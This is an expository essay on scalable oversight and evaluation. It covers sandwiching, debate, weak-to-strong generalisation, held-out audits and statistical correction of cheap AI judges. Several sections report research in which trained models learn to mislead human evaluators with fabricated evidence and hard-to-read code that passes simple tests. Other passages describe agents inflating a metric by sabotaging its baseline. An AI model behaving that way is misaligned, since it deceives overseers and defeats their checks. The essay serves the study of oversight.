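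Participants developed their own tactics. On MMLU, they came to trust the model's statements of fact and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked whether each of the four answers was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not build on its earlier responses. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and then searched for it. The foundation's staff member could similarly ask which page of which appendix names the data set, then check that page.

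The participants' combined answers were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, they reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those 84 answers were correct. A supervisor in that position can't tell which of the model's answers to rely on, even though her average accuracy has gone up.

The experiment also departed from the design in two ways. First, the experimenters showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no real supervisor of an unchecked task would have. This probably taught them little, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 per cent between the first and second halves of the assisted work, but it did let them see which tactics worked. Second, the experimenters dropped one participant from each group of five. Those two people scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided, better than the model, so they weren't non-experts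 in the required sense. Removing them makes sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it also makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

### What the pairs may really have been doing

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who exchanged more than one round of conversation with the model on an MMLU question were significantly less likely to answer it correctly. They found the same pattern in a replication. They suggest that many participants may have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

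That rule can produce a score well above what the person or the model gets alone. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses the rest from four options, which gives her 40 + 15 = 55. The model alone gets 65 per cent right. If she answers the 40 she knows and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, and the model is right on 65 per cent of those too, she scores 40 + 39 = 79 without detecting any of the model's mistakes. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for MMLU.

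The finding about longer conversations could also be explained by people talking longer about harder questions. Even so, the simple rule can explain much of the gain. This matters because the rule stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. If the foundation's staff member knows nothing about statistics that the system doesn't, she can contribute only by judging its work.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which participants would know little about the subject themselves. They gave 192 people two-option questions from specialised fields, on which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4, was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct, talked to the model, and estimated again. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.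 Reading arguments for both sides is a standard remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. The model was right on three times as many questions as it got wrong, so a small loss on the first group can cancel a larger gain on the second. As an invented example, suppose people judge correctly on 90 per cent of the questions the model gets right and 30 per cent of those it gets wrong, for an overall score of 75 per cent. If the extra arguments change these to 86 and 42, the overall score is still 75. The foundation might well prefer the second pattern, because accepting a bad report could ruin the whole programme, while rejecting a sound one only creates some extra work.

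In a second study, participants read long answers by the same model and could check them online. One group also received a research plan from the model for checking its claims. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who spends an afternoon looking up terms from the foundation's report may find that they are all real and feel reassured about a conclusion she still hasn't tested.

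These results set a minimum standard for assisted oversight: the supervisor should be right more often than if she accepted every answer. If the model is right three times in four, a supervisor who accepts everything is also right three times in four, but her approval doesn't help anyone tell which answers are good. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better of the two, which is the case that matters for oversight, pairs typically did worse than the AI alone. The review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so that average may not describe current systems.

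### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer picks the winner. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, because an opponent can point out the flaw in a false claim. The foundation's staff member might never think to ask about shared data, but a copy of the system arguing that the conclusion is unsound would have good reason to bring it up.

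An advantage of debate as a test is that the experimenter knows one copy is trying to mislead the judge, because it was assigned the wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues point out that even a normally honest model will then produce capable misleading arguments, which makes the trial harder and more realistic. However, a model told to defend a falsehood may do it badly, especially after training that rewarded truthful answers. Judges who see through such a model might still be misled by one that gives false answers without being told to.

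The results depend heavily on the comparison. In the usual baseline, which Michael and colleagues (2023) called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so did worse as the consultants improved. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a single adviser, but it follows partly from the set-up, because a judge who always agrees with such an adviser will be right only half the time.

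How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline. Suppose judges are right 72 per cent of the time after a debate and 50 per cent after consultancy, where a model defends an answer it has been assigned. If the model may instead choose which answer to defend, and chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it does better than the judges of debates. Recchia and colleagues report that this weaker-looking baseline, open consultancy, was hard to beat reliably, both in their own work and in experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges in place of people. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models specifically to debate, and in their strongest baseline the judge reads a separate case for each answer, with no exchange between the two sides. So when judges do well after a debate, part of the reason may be that they saw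 both cases, which is much easier to arrange than a debate.

A foundation that reads that debate outperformed a single adviser should ask how often the adviser was wrong and who set that rate. If the foundation's own system is right about most bodies of research, consultancy with an adviser that is right only half the time is the wrong comparison.

### Supervisors who know what they want

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains in a more recent sandwiching experiment, which addresses a different difficulty: users want a website but can't write professional requirements for one. The system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. The user may also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each branch, the system updates its estimate of what the user wants and adjusts the remaining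 questions. At the end, it writes the requirements document.

The experimenters started from real websites and wrote down the requirements that each one satisfied. The score is the share of these hidden requirements that the final document meets. Over 37 cases with GPT-5 writing the documents, the tree of questions scored 0.670, ordinary conversation scored 0.503, and a coding tool that asked nothing scored 0.481. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 0.618, 0.565 and 0.597 respectively. The headline improvement of 54 per cent comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with which the tree of questions scored 0.554 and ordinary conversation scored 0.359. But ordinary conversation did unusually badly with that model, and the improvement over Google's coding tool, which scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, is 19 per cent.

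In the main experiment, a language model that could see the hidden requirements played each user, and another language model graded the documents. The experimenters also hired one human non-expert for ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. This result is encouraging, but one person and ten cases are very little evidence.

More importantly, the supervisor in this experiment already has the answer in some form, since it is her own wish, and the problem is to elicit it. The foundation has a similar problem when it decides what it means by a "sound" conclusion, and a series of small choices could help, such as whether to accept only randomised trials or other evidence as well. But questioning the staff member can't reveal whether twenty papers share a data set, because she doesn't know.

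Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning model. When the reward came only from users, as a penalty for each "don't care", the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward based on the hidden requirements raised it to 0.559. Those requirements are the reference standard, and training on the reference standard is not allowed in a sandwiching experiment, so only the 0.536 result bears on oversight without experts.

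### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Experiments with human supervisors are slow and expensive. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model and examined what a larger model learns from the small model's flawed instruction. Its procedure has three steps, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept.

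First, the experimenters train a small model on correct answers. It still makes many mistakes, and its accuracy is the weak score. Next, they have the small model label new examples and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong score. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers. That copy's accuracy is the strong ceiling, which shows how well the large model can do with good supervision.

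The large model is trained to reproduce the small model's labels, so it might copy the errors too. Researchers hope that it already understands the task well from its earlier training on a vast amount of text, and that the weak labels only need to indicate which task is intended. Similarly, an experienced statistician who sees how a careless assistant sorted a hundred studies into "sound" and "unsound" might work out what the assistant was trying to do and do it better.

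The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score).

The share of the gap recovered is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the small model sorts 60 per cent of studies correctly, the large model trained on its labels sorts 75 per cent, and the ceiling is 85 per cent. The share recovered is then 15/25, or 60 per cent. But the ceiling is only the accuracy the large model reached after one round of training on correct labels. If better training would have raised it to 95 per cent, the share recovered is 15/35, or 43 per cent. An experimenter who underestimates the large model's ability will therefore overestimate how much of it her method has elicited.

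All three scores require a test set with correct answers, and the ceiling also requires correct answers for training. Burns and colleagues say that nobody will have these for tasks that people can't evaluate, and that they used correct labels for scientific purposes. So the measure can't be computed for the questions where it would be most useful. If the specialists can't answer a question, the foundation could still train a large model on weak labels, but it couldn't score the result.

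### How much of the gap the models recovered

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task, and the results differ so much that an average would be misleading.

On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as common sense, ethics and sentiment, large models recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half. The experimenters then added a term to the training that rewards the large model for confidence in its own answer, even when it disagrees with the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

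On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain. Supervisors closer in size to the student did better, sometimes recovering over 40 per cent, but for a given supervisor the share recovered fell as the student grew. Training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one, improved the chess results but gave only small improvements on the language questions and none on the third task.

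The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, using the data behind ChatGPT. The large models usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. The low figure is discouraging because, of the three tasks, this one is the closest to marking the foundation's report. The "correct" label is also only the answer that human raters preferred, so a model that recovered the entire gap would be excellent at predicting approval, which is the proxy the foundation was worried about.

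Correct answers also helped in less obvious ways. The large models tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learnt their supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment requires checking against correct answers. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. They also say they compared results with the correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

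### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a model more capable than themselves. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model, trained on human labels, might learn to give the answer a person would give, including the mistakes. A large model has had no comparable training in imitating a small one, and in the experiment, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The foundation's system was trained on a great deal of human writing and may be able to predict accurately what a hurried reader would conclude from sixty papers, so training it on that reader's verdicts could teach it to reproduce them.

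The other difference is that the large model's training text contained people answering questions much like those in the experiment, so the small supervisor needed only to draw out something familiar. Abilities beyond any human's may have no such examples in the training text and could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the experimenters had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer image models that had never seen labelled images. The newer models did much better than AlexNet.

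That result depends on how good the supervisor is. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeats the image experiment with AlexNet at different stages of its training. When the supervisor's accuracy is close to the student's ceiling of 74 per cent, the student recovers a good part of the gap, but the share falls steadily as the supervisor gets worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by deriving mathematical limits on the student's error and tracing the main ones to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. A weak supervisor must therefore still be fairly good and have a fair idea of how uncertain it is. The MMLU participants whose confident answers were wrong nearly a fifth of the time would not have met the second condition.

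### AI agents that optimise the measure

The performance gap recovered is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can search for methods that raise it. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic in which people supplied the measure and agents optimised it. They expect agents to eventually propose their own measures, and worry that any hidden flaw in one would carry over into all the research that optimises it.

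Optimising even a sound measure can produce gains that aren't real. Suppose agents try 100 methods, each of which truly recovers 50 per cent of the gap, and chance shifts each measured result with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest result will be nearly 63 per cent on average, but the method that produced it is no better than the others and will recover about 50 per cent on fresh tasks. A person who tries five methods faces the same problem on a much smaller scale.

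Agents could also raise the share of the gap recovered without improving the student. In the earlier example, with scores of 60, 75 and 85, training the ceiling model badly enough to score only 80 increases that share from 60 to 75 per cent. Experimenters can rule this out by fixing the weak score and the ceiling before the agents start. To correct for the selection effect, they also need to run the winning method once on tasks and models for which the agents never saw a score. If agents such as those of Wen and colleagues find a gain, only the part that remains in this test should count. The new tasks also have known answers, so a remaining gain shows only that the method carries over from some checkable tasks to others.

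### Finished research as a test set

Besides tasks that are too hard only for laypeople, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research completed after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) as a second stand-in for tasks that are hard for anyone to supervise. The tester knows the result, but the model faces a question that was still open when its training data ended.

Suppose a system's training data end in March, and the results of a large trial of a reading programme are published in September. The foundation could give the system the papers that existed in March, ask whether their main conclusion is sound, and compare the system's report with the trial's results. If the foundation did this for fifty questions, it would have a record of the system's judgement that didn't depend on anybody's opinion of the reports.

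Testing a system on finished research can catch errors that the specialists share, which a sandwiching experiment can't. Physicists serving as the experts in a sandwiching experiment in 1880 would have marked a system down for doubting the aether, but later evidence would have vindicated it. Because the two methods make different errors, agreement between them is stronger evidence than more results from either one alone.

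A system can report the evidence faithfully and still not match the later result, because even sixty good papers can point the wrong way. In March, a faithful system might have said with 70 per cent confidence that the programme works, and the trial might then have found no effect. Marking that report as a failure would reward systems that guess boldly and happen to be right. It is better to judge forecasts in groups. Of fifty conclusions in which the system has 70 per cent confidence, about 35 should hold up. If the questions are independent, chance alone would often produce anything from 29 to 41, so fifty cases will reveal gross overconfidence but not a modest bias. A system could also pass by giving every conclusion much the same probability, so the foundation should check that it gives higher probabilities to the conclusions that later hold up than to those that don't.

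The tester also has to make sure that the AI couldn't have found the result. The trial's investigators may have presented early findings at a conference in February, or the system may have access to the internet. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models, because more research has been finished since their training ended and can be used for questions. But an older model may fail for lack of ability. Newer models have later training cutoffs, so the foundation will have to keep adding new questions to its test set.

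A final limit is that finished research includes only questions that a study could settle. Other questions may stay open for decades because the evidence is ambiguous or the terms are unclear, and an AI's record on settled questions is weaker evidence of how it would handle these.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments that go beyond asking for a verdict. Testers could give an agent the notes, code and drafts from the middle of a completed project and compare how well it and people continue the work. They could have laypeople use an agent to work on problems that have already been solved, varying how the team reviews its work. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team looks for them with an agent's help. The last experiment suits the foundation well, because the foundation could plant the shared data set itself and wouldn't need anyone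 to discover the truth.

### From relative to absolute difficulty

Except for those using finished research, these designs test a method on relative difficulty, meaning that the task is too hard for the supervisor in the experiment but not for everyone. The foundation also cares about absolute difficulty, where no specialist can say whether the conclusion is sound. To apply the results there, it has to assume that what held on checkable tasks also holds on tasks nobody can check.

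There is a good argument that the two cases are alike in the way that matters, because a system can respond only to what it can observe. If it is writing for a staff member who can't follow the statistics, and it sees no sign that specialists already have the answer, its situation is the same whether or not those specialists exist. If it still traces the shared data set and reports it, it has passed up a real opportunity to do less work and look better. The supervisor's position is also similar. Bowman and colleagues point out that their non-experts have a capable but untrustworthy model and no simple way to be certain of any decision, much as people will with more capable systems.

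One can also argue that the level of the best human expert is not a special threshold, since it depends on who happens to have studied what. If the same method lets schoolchildren supervise undergraduate-level work, undergraduates supervise doctoral-level work, and recent PhDs supervise the work of leading specialists, it would be odd for it to fail just beyond the level of the best specialists.

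However, when experts can judge a task, their reasoning is usually in textbooks and papers that the model has learnt from. Bowman and colleagues concede that questions like theirs are common on the web, so their model had to some extent been trained for the task. A system may report shared data sets faithfully because specialists have rewarded it for doing so on thousands of earlier reports, and hiding the specialists during the test would not undo that training. This would explain good behaviour towards an ignorant supervisor, but it gives no reason to expect the same on questions where no specialist could have given the reward.

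Laypeople's mistakes also differ from mistakes that all specialists share. When a layperson gets a question wrong that specialists can answer, an argument that would correct her already exists, and a debater or a careful question may bring it out. When the specialists are all wrong, such an argument may not exist yet, or it may be one that Bowkis and colleagues fear no human could follow. They note that testers can currently try out their techniques reliably only on models weaker than people, and that these techniques may not work beyond human level.

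The way researchers improve their methods adds to the doubt. In sandwiching, the experimenter uses the experts' judgments to decide which method to keep. After ten rounds of revision, her method may work well, but each revision relied on information she won't have when no expert knows the answer. For a fair test, she should stop revising the method and then apply it once in a field where she has never seen the experts' judgments.

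These objections weaken some claims more than others. A test with hidden specialists recreates most of the conditions that matter for the claim that a system doesn't exploit a supervisor's ignorance, and the remaining doubt is about how the system was trained. The test gives much less support to the claim that the system will be *right* where nobody knows the answer, because being right there takes knowledge that may not exist in any of the test tasks.

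The foundation can test part of the inference by varying the gap in expertise between supervisors and specialists. It might recruit supervisors at four levels of training, from school-leavers to junior statisticians, and use the results for the top three levels to predict how well the same method works for the school-leavers, who are furthest from the specialists. Burns and colleagues list reliable extrapolation of this sort, across many orders of magnitude, as an open problem. In their experiments, the share of the performance gap recovered rose with the size of the student on language questions but fell on chess, so someone who had seen only the language results would have confidently made the wrong prediction about chess.

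A method's failures on these tasks are more likely than its successes to carry over to harder questions. Suppose that even with the method's help, the staff member still approves reports that overlook a shared data set, and the specialists reject them. She is unlikely to do better with the same method on a question that the specialists can't answer either.

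## Auditing a small sample at high cost and keeping it out of training

Questions with known answers may not be typical of the questions a system gets in ordinary use, so an audit samples from the system's ordinary work. Suppose the foundation and others like it have used the system for a year to write 10,000 reports, and a reader has quickly passed or failed each one. An auditor draws 200 of the reports at random, checks each one far more thoroughly than anybody could check all 10,000, and counts how often the readers were wrong. This check might be several weeks of work by specialists, a replication of the original studies, or a wait to see whether the reading programme helps. The audit is "held out" if nobody uses its results to train the system or to choose between versions of it.

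The draw has to be random for the 200 results to apply to the other 9,800. It should also happen after the system has finished writing, so that nothing in the task can reveal which reports the specialists will examine. The specialists shouldn't see the readers' marks. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to handle reports on which the specialists reach no verdict, since dropping them would probably remove the hardest cases. If the specialists give up on 15 of the 200, she can state the pass rate twice, once counting all 15 as failures and once as passes, and the two figures will differ by 7.5 percentage points.

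### What a clean audit supports

Suppose the specialists find nothing wrong with any report they check. If the system fails on a share *p* of all its reports, the chance of drawing *n* reports without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean sample would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If all *n* audits are clean, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. The limit is therefore 6 per cent after 50 clean audits and 1 per cent after 300. At the earlier price of 20,000 dollars a check, 300 audits cost 6 million dollars. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 clean audits and 60 million dollars.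 A single failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

All of this applies only to failures that the specialists notice. The auditor can estimate how many they miss by mixing in some reports in which she has planted errors. If they catch 60 per cent of those, *n* audits are equivalent to roughly 0.6*n* audits that catch every failure, so the limit becomes 5/*n*, and 300 clean audits support a claim of "under 1.7 per cent". The limit may need to be higher still, because planted errors may be easier to find than the system's own.

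### Correcting the cheap score

When an audit does find failures, the auditor will want to estimate the true pass rate, and it seems wasteful to ignore the readers' 10,000 marks. Taking those marks at face value would be worse. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations in which an AI system acts as judge either treat its verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the audits to estimate how far off the cheap score is:

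corrected pass rate = cheap pass rate on all tasks + average of (audit result − cheap result) on the audited tasks,

where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose the readers passed 92 per cent of the 10,000 reports. Among the 200 audited reports, the specialists reject 40 that the readers passed (20 per cent) and accept 4 that the readers failed (2 per cent). The average difference between the specialists' verdicts and the readers' is (4 − 40)/200, or −18 points, so the corrected pass rate is 92 − 18 = 74 per cent.

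The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate is hardly more precise than one based on the 200 audits alone. Each audited report contributes a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and the variance of these differences is 0.22 − 0.18² = 0.1876. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3.1 points, and chance variation in the 10,000 marks adds almost nothing to it. If the auditor uses only the 200 audits, of which 148 passed, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26/200), which is also about 3.1 points.

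She can do slightly better by averaging the two estimates with the best weights, which are about equal here. The standard error then falls to 2.9 points, as if she had done 224 audits instead of 200. The marks would help far more if the readers made fewer mistakes. With 3 per cent false passes and 1 per cent false failures, the corrected rate would be 90 per cent with a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 from the audits alone.

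### How much a cheap judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in many cases a cleverer method can't get more out of the readers' marks. Their theorem covers pass-or-fail scores on randomly drawn tasks, and methods whose estimates are right on average. If the judge agrees with the audit at least half the time, but no more often than the system's own work is right, then the judge's scores can at most double the value of the audits, no matter how many scores there are. An auditor who would need 200 audits without the judge still needs at least 100 with it.

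A judge that approves everything agrees with the specialists exactly as often as the system is right. A judge that meets the condition is therefore no more accurate than one that approves everything, although its verdicts may still be informative, because it may be more likely to reject the worse reports. As systems improve, approving everything becomes more accurate, so a given judge is more likely to meet the condition.

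In the foundation's example, the readers agree with the specialists on 78 per cent of reports and the system is right on 74 per cent, so that result does not quite apply. A more general version by Dorner and colleagues covers such cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, the saving is at most a factor of 2/ε. The readers are wrong on 22 per cent of reports and the system on 26 per cent, which gives a limit of about 2.4. The actual factor is only 1.12 (224/200).

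Savings on real data are also often far below the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several judges on MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons graded by experts. With pass-or-fail scores, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. When the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict, the saving was larger and slightly exceeded a factor of two for one model only a little weaker than the judge. They also report that in earlier studies, correction rarely increased the effective number of audits by more than half.

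Their argument applies to any cheap evaluator, including a hurried person. It doesn't rule out larger savings where checking the work is much easier than doing it, which may be true of part of the foundation's problem. An AI judge could probably confirm that a page the report cites names the data set, and leave the specialists to decide how much the overlap matters.

A high rate of agreement is also a poor guide to whether a judge can rank systems. If a judge agrees with the specialists on 95 per cent of reports, its score for any one system can still be 5 points too high or too low, so it reliably ranks two systems only when their true scores differ by more than 10. It can even rank systems in reverse order. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and every system is right wherever the judge would be, and on some other questions too. The judge is mistaken on those other questions,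 so it marks the correct answers wrong, and the best system gets the lowest score. If the foundation bought a system that was better than its AI judge at spotting shared data, the judge might well give it a lower score for being better.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

The specialists so far could judge a whole report, but perhaps nobody can when the research draws on several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to audit with people who each know only one part of the question. Suppose the system has to say which of four faults most undermines a body of research, and the foundation has one specialist for each fault. For each case, the auditor picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's fault is the main one. A "yes" gives her the correct answer, while a "no" rules out only that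 fault, so she knows the system was wrong if it chose it.

If the system avoids the eliminated option in a share *q* of these cases, its accuracy with *K* options is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). With four options and *q* at 90 per cent, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. An elimination gives less information than a full verdict, so for a system that is right 74 per cent of the time, the auditor needs about 740 eliminations to match the precision of 200 full verdicts.

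The method depends on choosing the specialist at random. If an auditor instead sends each case to the specialist who seems most relevant, the wrong answer eliminated is no longer random, and the formula gives the wrong result. Each specialist also has to be right about the fault she specializes in, and the question has to break down into a fixed list of options, unlike "How much less should we believe this conclusion?"

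### Reusing a correction, and how training spoils it

Because audits are expensive, an evaluator might do only one, use it to estimate the cheap judge's error rates, and apply those rates to every later version of the system, which assumes that they stay the same. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of expert verdicts to turn a limit on real failures into a limit on failures that the judge reports. If a judge flags 80 per cent of bad reports and 5 per cent of good ones, and the foundation will tolerate 10 per cent bad reports, then the judge should flag no more than 5 + (80 − 5) × 0.10 = 12.5 per cent of all reports.

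The error rates also determine whether an uncorrected judge overrates or underrates a system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a threshold for the true share of a system's outputs that are good, below which the judge overrates the system and above which it underrates it. The foundation's readers pass 97 per cent of good reports but catch only 23 per cent of bad ones. That puts the threshold at about 97 per cent, so they would overrate nearly any system the foundation could buy.

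But these calculations assume the error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may work better for some models than for others, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than an estimate for a single model. The danger is greatest when the newer model was trained more on the judge's approval, which may change how convincing its mistakes are.

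Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this change in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training in which people's ratings supply the score. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice between two options. In the other, it wrote programs for problems from the APPS collection, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. The models had seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

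Live human ratings were too expensive to use in training, so the experimenters used substitutes. For the stories, they used models that predict human judgements, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories and another on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

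The table gives the results in percentages, except for the change in approval, which is in points.

| | Stories, trained on verdicts about arguments | Stories, trained on chatbot preferences | Programs, trained on two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

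Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than someone tossing a coin.

The models were about as good at the tasks after training as before, so ability can't explain the rise in approval. Lazy evaluators can't explain it either, since they used their full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less, so the fault lay mainly in what the training rewarded.

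Suppose the foundation had audited its readers before a round of training like this and found that they approved 90 per cent of good reports and 41 per cent of bad ones. After training, they approve 65 per cent of the bad ones and still 90 per cent of the good ones. The system is right half the time, as before, so the readers now approve 77.5 per cent of all reports. If the foundation uses the old error rates to correct for its readers' mistakes, it estimates the system's accuracy at (77.5 − 41)/(90 − 41), or about 74 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. It therefore needs a new audit after each round of training.

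These results also bear on Ngo's argument that a system won't game a check it was never trained on. The human evaluators played no part in the training, yet the wrong programs often passed three to five tests that the evaluators had just written. So keeping a check out of training isn't enough if it resembles the one used in training. However, the more thorough checks, untimed readers for the stories and the full set of tests for the programs, showed that the work had hardly improved. The foundation's specialists have weeks rather than the minutes the evaluators had, so the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on a slightly better check than against relying on a much better one.

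### Code that passes its tests

For software, the low-effort check is usually a set of automatic tests, which confident prose can't affect. Even so, a more laborious check can give quite a different result.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38 per cent of runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed the code and counted a task as complete only if the work had no fault that would keep it out of the project. The agents often produced code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it lacked its own tests, broke the project's formatting rules, or was hard to read or maintain.

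The study covered few tasks and only one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing, so its result is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer either accepts ("merges") or sends back. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests, that developers use to compare models. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects that the problems come from and gave them 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 problems. It also mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

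The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of those 47. The projects had merged all of them, so the rejections reflect taste, changing standards, or the artificial setting. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent of its solutions accepted scores 50. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

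METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With 47 solutions, the 68 per cent has a standard error of almost 7 points. Dividing 34 by 61 or 75, one standard error lower or higher, gives 56 or 45 instead of 50. That wouldn't remove a gap of this size, but reporting 24.2 to one decimal place seems too precise.

The gap is harder to interpret. Some rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style. METR doesn't claim that the agents were unable to satisfy the maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, and METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The results also don't show apparent-success seeking, because an agent that honestly tried to fix the bug but didn't know the project's customs would have produced much the same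 gap. METR could separate these explanations by giving the agents the maintainers' standards and varying the review the agents expected.

The maintainers also worked without the automatic tools they normally use, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations behind. The automatic scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. But that difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

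Automated checks can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests can reject valid solutions, because they were written to check one particular change. On this benchmark, METR found such an error in only 1 of the 27 problems where maintainers looked at solutions that had failed the tests. An auditor who examines only work that passed the automated check will miss these errors and underrate the system, so she also needs to sample work that failed.

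### How an audit wears out

Choosing the best of several audited versions inflates the winner's score, just as it does when AI agents try many training methods and keep the best. Suppose the supplier has 20 versions of its system, all right 80 per cent of the time, and pays for 100 audits of each. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner's score will average about 87.5 per cent. With 300 audits per version, the inflation would still be about 4.3 points. It would be smaller if all 20 versions wrote about the same tasks, because some of the chance error would then be common to all of them.

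The 3/*n* limit fails in the same way. A system that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 100 audits. If the supplier tests 20 such systems, the chance that at least one passes every audit is about 62 per cent. A buyer who hears only about that one will believe, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 3 per cent.

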